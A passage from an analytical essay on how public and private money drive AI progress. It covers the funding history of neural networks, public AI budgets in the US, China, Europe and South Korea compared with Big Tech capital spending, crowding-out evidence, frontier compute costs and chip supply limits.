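| Back-propagation, a way to train networks with several layers (1986) | US Office of Naval Research | System Development Foundation |
| Convolutional networks for reading digits (1989–1998) | Images from the US Postal Service and the US standards institute | AT&T's Bell Labs |
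| Long short-term memory, a network for sequences (1997) | German Research Foundation | None acknowledged |
| Deep belief networks, which revived interest in many-layered networks (2006) | Two Canadian federal funders and an Ontario trust | Gatsby Charitable Foundation |
| ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs (2009) | US National Science Foundation | Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo |

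Public money appears in every row, but its role varies widely. Bell Labs paid LeCun and his colleagues to develop convolutional networks, and the government supplied test data. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, has said that she failed to win the federal grants she applied for to build it, so public funders missed an excellent investment. But she organised the photographs using WordNet, a database of English words that US agencies had supported for years.

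Competitions also helped and cost little. The European Union funded an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, and the ImageNet contest began alongside it in 2010. When every entry takes the same test, researchers can show that an unfashionable method works without first convincing a grant committee. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Within months, researchers who had ignored neural networks for years took them up.

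The network also needed graphics cards, which its designers bought in a shop. These had become fast and cheap because people wanted better video games. Without them, the Canadian grants would have kept a group of capable researchers employed but would not have produced the 2012 result. This is as one would expect if ideas, chips and data are complements. In the 1980s even a very large sum could not make up for the lack of chips and data, but once both were plentiful, a small sum spent on ideas achieved a great deal.

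### What the cases leave open

These episodes suggest that public funding achieved little of what its sponsors wanted when methods and computers were inadequate, and mattered most when it kept a neglected approach alive. That would not surprise I. J. Good and his successors, but the episodes are weaker evidence than they look because people chose them after seeing how they ended. The Canadian grants are famous because neural networks succeeded. Nobody has a comparable list of unfashionable ideas that received half a million dollars a year and failed, so the typical return on such a grant is unknown.

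It is also unclear how long the field would have waited without Canadian funding. In 2011 a Swiss group trained convolutional networks on graphics cards and won a traffic sign recognition contest, so somebody would probably have achieved a result like the 2012 one within a few years. But the Swiss group also relied heavily on public grants. Removing one country's funding might have delayed the field by a year or two, while removing all public funding might have delayed it much longer, since AT&T had wound down the convolutional network project at Bell Labs after the company split up in 1996.

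Measuring the effect of the British cuts would require knowing what would have happened if the council had bought Edinburgh its computer. Other countries are poor comparisons because ideas and people cross borders. British researchers could read American papers, and Hinton could leave. A national cut can therefore seriously damage one country's research while harming worldwide research much less.

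Even if we could reliably judge that a funding cut caused some delay, we would not know how long the delay was. Suppose that governments had doubled their spending on neural networks throughout the 1970s and 1980s. The 2012 result might have come a few months earlier if researchers were mainly waiting for cheap chips, or several years earlier if they were mainly short of people to work out training methods. The historical record fits either possibility.

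## Public AI budgets beside private capital

The United States government funds research on almost every part of AGI listed in the components argument. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual account for Congress, sorts federal computing research into twelve areas, and the AI area includes work on perception, learning, planning and reasoning. For fiscal year 2025, agencies also had an estimated $428 million for robots and autonomous systems and $906 million for electronics, most of it at DARPA. Premise 2, that governments fund each part, is therefore true of at least one large government.

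It is harder to tell whether the sums are large, because figures for public AI spending count different things. Some include money that governments have announced but not yet requested, or have requested but legislatures may refuse. Some totals cover one year and others cover five or more. Many of the largest sums are for data centres rather than research.

### Federal research in the United States

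Federal agencies had about $4.2 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2025, up from $3.9 billion the year before. Each total adds funding for programmes that are mainly about AI to the AI share of other programmes, such as those on cybersecurity or data analysis. The National Science and Technology Council lists the two separately.

| Fiscal 2025, $ million | Mainly AI | AI share of other programmes | Total |
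|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 289 | 976 | 1,265 |
| National Science Foundation | 549 | 341 | 890 |
| Defense, including DARPA | 754 | 101 | 855 |
| Energy, including nuclear weapons | 481 | 165 | 646 |
| All others | 284 | 252 | 536 |
| Total | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 |

The $4.2 billion overstates what goes into making AI itself more capable, because the biggest funder is a medical agency. It pays for better methods of reading scans in order to treat patients, though these may turn out to help AI in general. In other ways the total is too low. It leaves out purchases of finished systems, and neither the National Security Agency nor the intelligence agencies' research office reports a sum of its own, although both take part in the programme. The figures are budget authority, which is permission to commit money, so agencies may pay some of it out in later years.

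For fiscal 2026 the president requested just over $2.8 billion, about a third less. Congress probably approved more. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* finds that lawmakers gave all five agencies it examined more than the president requested. The 2025 estimate is therefore a safer guide to current funding than the 2026 request.

Federal agencies also buy AI. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites Brookings Institution data showing about $7.2 billion allocated to federal AI contracts through March 2026. Suppliers may spend part of that revenue on research, but no public figure shows how much.

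### The Genesis Mission and the military's request

The Genesis Mission, a federal programme begun in November 2025, applies AI to scientific research. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put federal commitments to it at more than $5 billion. The announcement gives no breakdown, and it counts datasets and research facilities among the contributions of more than 15 agencies. It also gives no period, so the total can't be converted into an annual figure. Adding it to the $4.2 billion would count some money twice.

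The cash that can be traced is much smaller. According to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Energy Department awarded $320 million to build the programme's computing platform and offered another $294 million to research teams. Most of this money came from the department's regular appropriations. The teams will work on subjects such as chronic disease, the electricity grid and new materials. A few projects, such as one on microelectronics, could also improve AI, but the programme mostly uses AI to speed up other sciences.

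The Energy Department's request for fiscal 2027 would mostly shift money from research in fields such as physics and chemistry to AI supercomputers. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.10 billion less than Congress provided for 2026. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports a request for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in a new office. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows an increase of only $116 million across all the department's science programmes.

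The Department of War has asked for far more. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, which would pay for government-owned computing centres, some capacity that contractors own and run, and portable computers for use near the front. The overview requests another $2.9 billion for other AI projects, most of them classified. A further $53.6 billion for drones should be counted separately, since it would buy aircraft, air defences and logistics.

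MeriTalk, a trade publication, describes the $46 billion as part of a multi-year effort, to be paid for through a separate budget bill instead of the yearly defence appropriation. The funding is not certain. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* found only $4.2 billion of it in the procurement accounts and no earlier funding for the programme. Spread over four years, the whole sum would come to $11.5 billion a year, nearly three times the federal budget for AI research. Most of the computers would serve military users, although the plan includes capacity for training models.

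### China

China publishes no total for public AI spending. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, which advises the White House, examined the country's more transparent funding programmes and still found it "not possible to credibly estimate" the Chinese government's wider civilian spending on AI research.

The most quoted estimate of Chinese AI spending comes from Bank of America. VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions* reports that the bank expected a total of $84–98 billion in 2025, including $56 billion of public money. China's whole public budget for science and technology that year, central and local, was 1.24 trillion yuan, or about $175 billion, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. AI is unlikely to have taken a third of that budget, so the $56 billion probably includes data centres and stakes in companies. It is not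 directly comparable to the American $4.2 billion, which measures research.

A Chinese national AI investment fund launched in 2025 has 60 billion yuan, about $9 billion, to invest over its lifetime. Bamboo Works also reports that the government was considering about 2 trillion yuan over five years, or some $57 billion a year, for a network of AI data centres, but had not finalised the plan.

The Chinese state probably puts more money into AI than American governments do. Recorded Future, a security company, judged so in early 2025, but noted that private investment in American AI companies vastly exceeded that in Chinese ones. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland institute, cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres last year as Chinese companies. A cut in public funding would therefore hurt more in China,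 partly because companies there have less money to fill the gap.

### Europe and South Korea

In February 2025 the European Union announced InvestAI, a programme with a headline figure of €200 billion. Only €50 billion of that was to come from the EU, according to DIGIT, and companies and investors had reportedly pledged the rest. The first public money would come from existing programmes, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). The plan includes a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", which ERA Portal Austria (2025) describes as data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

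The EU's regular spending is far lower. For several years the Commission has put AI spending from its research and digital programmes at about €1 billion a year. Headlines can make such spending look larger than it is. Silicon UK's *EU To Invest €1.3bn in AI, Cybersecurity, Digital Skills* reports €1.3 billion from the digital programme, but that covers three years and all three subjects. National governments in Europe also spend money on AI, and no official source gives a combined total.

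South Korea has one of the clearest annual figures. President Lee Jae-myung told parliament in November 2025 that the 2026 budget would include 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI, up from 3.3 trillion won. The sum covers more than research, including chips for public use, training and help for industry, but it is large for an economy less than a tenth the size of America's.

| Public money | Sum | Period | Mostly for | Status |
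|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research | $4.2 billion | Fiscal 2025 | Research | Appropriated |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Not stated | Research and facilities | Announced |
| US military AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Several years | Infrastructure | Requested |
| China, all public AI spending | $56 billion | 2025 | Mixed | Bank's estimate |
| China, data-centre network | About $285 billion | Five years | Infrastructure | Reported plan |
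| EU research and digital programmes | €1 billion | One year | Research and adoption | Planned |
| EU share of InvestAI | €50 billion | Several years | Infrastructure | Announced |
| South Korea | $7 billion | 2026 | Mixed | Proposed budget |

### Chip subsidies and tax relief

Some of the largest public support for AI is not counted in AI budgets. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for grants to chip factories and $11 billion for research, and a separate tax credit now covers 35 percent of a company's investment in such a factory. These programmes also support chips for cars and telephones. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of support for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

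Tax relief on equipment may be worth more to AI companies than all federal AI research. A July 2025 law lets any company deduct the full price of new equipment from its taxable profit in the year it buys the equipment. The ordinary schedule for computers lets it deduct a fifth of the price in the first year and the rest over the next five. Suppose American technology companies buy $300 billion of qualifying equipment in a year and earn enough profit to use the deduction. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, they pay about $50 billion less tax in the first year and $50 billion more over the following five. If their cost of capital is 7 percent a year, deferring the tax is worth about $7 billion to them.

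That is two thirds more than the $4.2 billion for research, but it may add much less to AI progress. The relief lowers the effective price of the equipment by just over 2 percent, and companies would have bought most of it anyway.

### Sovereign wealth funds

Governments also invest in AI through state-owned investors. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. Later that year, the state funds of Singapore and Qatar joined a $13 billion investment in Anthropic. This capital belongs to governments, so it counts as public funding, but the managers chose these companies for much the same reasons as other investors.

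A state fund eases a funding bottleneck only to the extent that it provides money nobody else would have. If private investors were competing to buy the same shares, the fund mostly replaced their money. Some purchases give AI companies no cash. Norway's oil fund owns large stakes in Microsoft and Alphabet, but when it buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to whoever sold them.

Estimates of AI investment by China's guidance funds, which are state-backed venture funds, depend heavily on what is counted. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the funds raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, and that nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. A quarter of the commitments, spread evenly, would be about $14 billion a year. An older study, CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*,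 estimates that the funds invested at most a few billion dollars a year in AI and says even this is likely an overstatement. The higher figure includes promised money and a broad class of "AI-related" firms, so the lower one is probably more accurate for the years CSET studied.

The United States has moved a little in the same direction. The Department of War requested $1.0 billion to start an investment fund that would buy stakes in technologies including AI hardware, then cover its costs from its returns without further appropriations.

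### The private side, and one ratio

Four American companies plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. The investor Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which means their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment:

| Plans for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
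|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The plans rose by about $80 billion in the first half of the year and then levelled off. Microsoft cut its figure in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it lacked money. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The four companies had spent about $500 billion by the end of September, though the exact figure depends on the accounting. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion, while Hisse.net's *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026) counts $496.7 billion.

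The midpoint of these four companies' October plans for investment in 2026 is $730 billion. That is $174 for every dollar of the $4.19 billion that the federal government set aside for AI research in fiscal 2025.

The ratio gives a fair idea of scale, but it compares different kinds of spending. Federal research money pays largely for people, while capital expenditure excludes most salaries. Many of the new data centres will run ordinary cloud services or existing models for customers instead of training new models, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. On the other hand, the ratio includes only these four companies, so it leaves out other private spending. It also compares a calendar year with an earlier fiscal year, and worldwide investment with one country's budget.

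Comparing similar kinds of spending gives smaller ratios. The military's $46 billion request for infrastructure, spread over four years, would be one dollar for every $63 that the companies invest in infrastructure. For research, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, not counting salaries, which is more than the $3.9 billion that all federal agencies had for AI research that year. Private spending is far larger on any of these measures, but the research gap is narrower than 174 to 1 suggests.

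### Whether public money attracts private money or replaces it

A large private sector could make public funding unnecessary, or make each public dollar go further. Public money can reduce private spending, which economists call crowding out. For example, a grant may pay for something a company would have bought anyway. Public projects can also bid up chip prices and researchers' salaries, so that everyone gets less for the same budget. Crowding in is the opposite effect, in which public spending makes private investment more attractive. A public laboratory may do this by showing that an idea works, training the people who can develop it, or building a facility that companies then use.

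Comparing public and private research budgets directly can't show which effect is larger, because governments may favour industries that are already growing. Both budgets would then rise together even if neither affected the other. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (a 2019 working paper, published in 2025), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen avoid this problem by using military budgets. Defence research spending rises and falls largely for political and military reasons, and some industries, such as aerospace, always receive much more of it than others. The economists predicted each industry's public research money from the national defence research total and the industry's usual share. They then tested whether private research rose in the industries where predicted public money rose.

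Across industries in the rich OECD countries and in separate data on French firms, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6 percent. The estimate in the working paper was 4.3 percent. Employment of researchers also rose, so the extra money did not all go into higher pay. The method is valid only if military build-ups affect private research mainly through public research, rather than, for instance, through the prospect of larger weapons orders.

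In an industry where companies spend $2 billion on research and the government spends $1 billion, these figures imply that an extra $100 million of public money brings in at least $100 million of private money. Applied to AI, the same percentages imply that a 10 percent increase in federal research funding, or $420 million, would raise company investment by more than $36 billion, which is absurd. The economists measured research, not data centres, and they studied industries where public money was a substantial part of the total. Their work makes crowding out less likely as a general rule, but it can't be used to estimate how much private AI spending another federal dollar would bring.

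How much research a public dollar adds depends largely on whether the recipient is short of money. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) compared small firms ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an Energy Department grant. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent, and the effect was stronger for firms with less access to finance. Larger follow-on grants did much less. If the same holds for AI, a public dollar should add more research at a university or a new company than at Google.

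InvestAI depends on public money attracting private investment that wouldn't otherwise happen. The EU would accept more of the risk in a shared fund, and by its own figures each public euro would come with three private ones. That ratio doesn't measure how much investment the fund would add, because some of those investors would have built data centres without the EU. China's experience suggests that public money may not be enough to attract private investment. Bamboo Works reports a widening gap in private AI investment between China and the United States, despite the large amount of state capital in Chinese AI.

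### What companies underfund

Companies generally spend too little on work that rivals can copy, such as a theorem, a public dataset or a shared test, and on ideas that may take twenty years to work. Neural networks were one such long-term idea before 2012. Federal agencies say their AI research is meant to complement industry's, and the National Science and Technology Council lists datasets, test environments and technical standards among its aims.

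The rule has important exceptions. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Meta released PyTorch, the software that most academic AI researchers use, and several companies give away trained models. A company can gain from sharing its work when free tools attract engineers or weaken a competitor, but it can stop sharing when its interests change. Leading developers now publish far less about how they train their best models than they did in 2017.

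Public money does not always go to neglected work either. CSET found that Chinese public AI research probably leans heavily towards applications and development. Much American public money, including most of the Genesis Mission's, also goes to applying existing methods to other fields.

Universities do most of the open, long-horizon research, but they have fallen far behind companies in computing power. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that they typically had one to eight chips for a project, often for only a few days at a time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers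 rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Its data cover only a fraction of all machines, but they show a clear shift toward company ownership.

Researchers can still do a lot with small budgets. Khandelwal and colleagues retrained a language model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on four chips in 18 days. Its original developers had used 64 chips for three days, nearly three times as much computing in total. Academics can also study models that companies release instead of training their own. They are at the greatest disadvantage when an idea's benefits appear only at large scale, because a small experiment may make a good idea look useless.

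Public funding could narrow the gap, but the cost would transform research budgets. If the EU's fund paid for its four gigafactories in full, each would take €5 billion, more than the US federal government spends on AI research in a year. A grant system of the present size can pay for neglected ideas and the training of researchers, but it can't also give every good research group the computing power of a leading company.

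Publicly funded training matters to companies too. Ahmed and colleagues report that about 70 percent of people with new American AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Many of them trained on public grants. A company that spends a hundred times as much as a research agency may still depend on that agency to train its staff, and the effects of cutting the agency's budget would take years to appear.

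### If private money retreats

Private funding could also shrink quickly, and by late 2026 the largest investors had little cash to spare. According to Hisse.net, the four companies' operations brought in $498 billion in the first nine months of the year, barely more than the $496.7 billion they invested. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Google and Meta stopped buying back shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

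Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their operations earned, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Only Microsoft had cash left over. The companies lost almost $900 billion in combined stock-market value after reporting these results, partly because of the spending and partly because Google's search business had slowed. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It adds that Bank of America thought investment by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would earn.

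Specialist AI developers have fewer resources of their own to draw on. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to bring in about $13 billion of revenue that year and to use up about $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029. These figures are out of date because OpenAI's sales and plans have grown greatly since, but the plan depended on investors to cover years of losses. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

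If lenders and investors stopped providing money, some AI spending would continue. At this year's rate, the four companies' operations earn about $660 billion a year, enough to cover roughly nine tenths of their planned investment. But some of those earnings come from AI developers that pay their cloud bills with investors' money, so a crash among the developers would reduce the companies' earnings. Shareholders might also demand that more of the cash be returned to them.

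Even after a severe crash, public research funding would be small beside private investment. If the four companies cut their investment by three quarters, to about $180 billion a year, and federal AI research stayed at $4.2 billion, the federal amount would rise from 0.6 to 2.3 percent of theirs. Adding $11.5 billion a year of military spending on infrastructure would bring the public total to almost 9 percent. Public money could not replace what the companies had withdrawn, but its influence would grow by more than the change in these percentages. Companies would probably cut speculative projects before products that earn money, and more start-ups would be short of finance, which is when Howell found that grants help most. Universities might also be able to rent chips cheaply from companies that had already bought them.

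If the market crashed, governments might cut AI funding too. Public agencies did so in the 1970s after AI disappointed them, and a crash would strengthen the case of anyone who thought the technology oversold. It would also reduce tax revenue. A government that wanted to keep large projects going would probably turn to loans and guarantees before research grants, because they cost less in the budget. The Department of War can already lend up to $200 billion for projects important to national defence, and has requested $20 billion to cover the expected cost of such loans. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee borrowing for AI chips. She withdrew the suggestion within a day, but private lenders were still eager to lend then.

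## What compute costs and where money stops helping

The effect of a change in funding depends on what AI developers would buy with the money. The few companies that train the most capable models, called frontier developers, spend more on compute than on anything else. They use it for final training runs, for experiments and other research, and for serving users.

### What a frontier developer pays for

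A final training run is the run that produces a model the company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate what such a run costs from the number of arithmetic operations in it:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. The Nvidia H800 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so a run of 10²⁵ operations at 25 percent utilisation needs about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which puts the cost of the same run between $12 million and $56 million.

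Final training runs account for a small share of what AI developers spend on research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that paid for the final runs of models it released. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over a year, they spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute, of which final runs took an estimated 23 and 12 percent, respectively. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the computing than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

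The estimate for OpenAI conflicts with a figure that Whitfill and Wu used to study whether experimental compute limits automated research. Based on a report by The Information, they assumed that research compute was a third as large as training compute. But if final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, the rest of its research used nine times as much compute as those runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of training, since many experiments are themselves training runs.

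Anthropic's accounts are more recent. The company filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides up its compute costs:

| Anthropic's compute, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
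| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Total | 2.33 | 8.95 |

Anthropic does not say how much of the amount in the third row went to final runs. OpenAI spends a larger share on serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, whereas research took the larger share in 2024. OpenAI has around a billion users, most of whom pay nothing.

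Zitron (2026) made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, by Jacobs, shows that research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which rents computers to OpenAI. The other $8.59 billion had to cover researchers' pay, data and compute from other suppliers.

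Estimates of staff costs are rougher. *How Much Does It Cost to Train Frontier AI Models?* (Cottier et al., 2024) attributed about a third of the cost of developing a model to researchers' pay. Anthropic's 2025 accounts are compatible with that. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, compute and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, which leaves 42 percent for staff, marketing and everything else.

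Nobody has published a reliable cost for the final run of a 2026 model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The formula above would give one if the developer disclosed the number of operations, but Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training compute for any model since 2024. They also found no figures for what developers spend on running AI systems that help with research. This spending may be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A rise from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, for example, could make the 2024 split a poor guide to current spending.

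### How much of the growth in compute comes from spending

The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. A training run's compute equals the value of its chips, times the computing speed per dollar of chips, times the length of the run. The growth in compute is therefore the product of the growth factors of these three, which lets us see how much of it came from money.

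Epoch AI's hardware data suggest that chip speed per dollar improves by up to about 1.4 times a year. If compute grows fivefold, spending and longer runs together must supply 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6 times. Should runs become 20 percent longer each year, the value of the chips still has to triple. When spending and run length both stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve:

| Yearly growth in spending and run length combined | Yearly growth in compute | Years to reach 1,000 times the compute |
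|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | 5× | 4 |
| 2× | 2.8× | 7 |
| 1.2× | 1.7× | 13 |
| None | 1.4× | 21 |

OpenAI's growth offers a rough check on this. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or 4.1-fold a year. Its spending on compute has been roughly tripling each year, and Anthropic's roughly quadrupling, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Dividing 4.1 by 3 suggests that the computing OpenAI gets per dollar grew nearly 1.4-fold a year. The match is partly luck, since one figure measures capacity at year's end and the other measures spending over time.

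Cottier and colleagues directly estimated that the cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of two to three each year for eight years, somewhat less than the 3.6 in the example. The trend has been uneven. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but GPT-5 was trained with less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI points out that companies kept building data centres while the growth of training runs slowed. That leaves them room to make future runs much larger.

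Progress also comes from better algorithms, which achieve the same result with fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that put this gain at between 3- and 10-fold a year. With compute also growing fivefold a year, "effective compute" grows 15- to 50-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending and longer runs account for nearly half of that growth at the low end and about a third at the high end.

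These shares probably understate the role of money, because developers also pay for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and some algorithms help mainly in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms made the main stage of training 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8 times for a small laboratory and 98 times for a large one.

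Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how this could make algorithms depend on compute. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose capability equals T multiplied by whichever of the two is smaller. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless T also rises. Real algorithms don't depend on compute this strictly, and the observed pattern may instead have arisen because researchers looked for methods that work at large scale, since their employers kept buying more compute.

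This history is hard to reconcile with the components argument. The budget for American federal AI research grew by about 8 percent in fiscal 2025, while OpenAI's spending on research and development more than doubled. Public grants helped produce many of the methods, but they did not pay for the rapid growth in compute. Without that growth, progress would have been slower, so premise 4 fails if it means that progress on the parts would have produced today's systems just as soon. The history is weaker evidence of what another billion dollars would do now. Investors paid for larger models after smaller ones had worked, so progress also caused some of the spending.

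Spending on compute can't triple every year for long. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. Tripling that each year would bring it to about $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of US GDP. Unless AI makes the economy much larger by then, spending will have to grow more slowly, and so will compute.

### Cheap copies and expensive firsts

Users pay far less for a given level of AI performance than they did a year ago, although researchers disagree on how much less. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell by a factor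 of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50.

Much of the gap probably arises because the two studies priced different things. Epoch AI compared prices per token, the word or fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. *The Price of Progress* compared the price of completing a whole test. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a low price per token doesn't always make a task cheap. If tokens become 50 times cheaper but the new model uses ten times as many, the task becomes five times cheaper.

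Some prices have fallen faster. ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles, reported in December 2025 that an OpenAI model had scored about 90 percent at $11.64 per puzzle. A year earlier, another OpenAI system had scored 88 percent at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. The earlier system made an unusually large number of attempts at each puzzle, so most prices will not have fallen as fast.

Prices can also move differently from costs. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, and a year later it kept 85 cents. Its customers may therefore have received only part of the savings from cheaper computing. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 and that its margins had not suffered.

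Over the same year, Anthropic's bill for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. A developer at the frontier has to try many ideas without knowing which will work. Later developers can copy the ideas that worked, which they learn about from publications and rumours, or they can train their own models on the outputs of better models. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training.

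If copying lets followers run fewer experiments, they should devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Still, MiniMax's research compute budget was less than 3 percent of OpenAI's.

Funding therefore matters most for doing something first. Suppose a final training run costs $1 billion today, and each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips improve by 1.4 times. Someone who knew the method could repeat the run for about $240 million next year and $57 million the year after. A public research agency could afford the $57 million run from an ordinary budget, even though it couldn't have paid for the original and all the failed experiments. Modest public funding can keep universities working on fairly recent models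 without making the most advanced ones arrive sooner.

### Waiting for chips and power

By 2026 some developers had more money than they could quickly turn into compute. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the balance sheet quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would pay for more than three years of compute at the company's third-quarter rate of nearly $10 billion per quarter. Yet the prospectus describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

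Anthropic bought most of its 2026 capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, before it knew how quickly sales would grow. In the second quarter, its revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic can rent more compute at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit. Another billion dollars in June would have bought some extra compute in 2026 and considerably more in 2027 or 2028.

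Part of the delay comes from the chips. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging to connect the two. Three companies make nearly all of this memory, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the packaging. Micron, one of the three memory makers, said in December 2025 that it had already sold its whole 2026 supply. It could meet only half to two thirds of the demand from several large customers.

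New factories take years to increase the supply of chips. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that a plant takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, but Wei expected this to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027.

Higher bids can still move existing supply towards AI. Micron decided to stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could serve larger customers, which gives the AI industry more chips. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, xAI's owner, now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. This mostly moves chips between developers. If every developer doubled its budget while the supply of compute could rise by only 10 percent, the average price would go up by about 80 percent, and most of the new money would pay suppliers more for the same compute.

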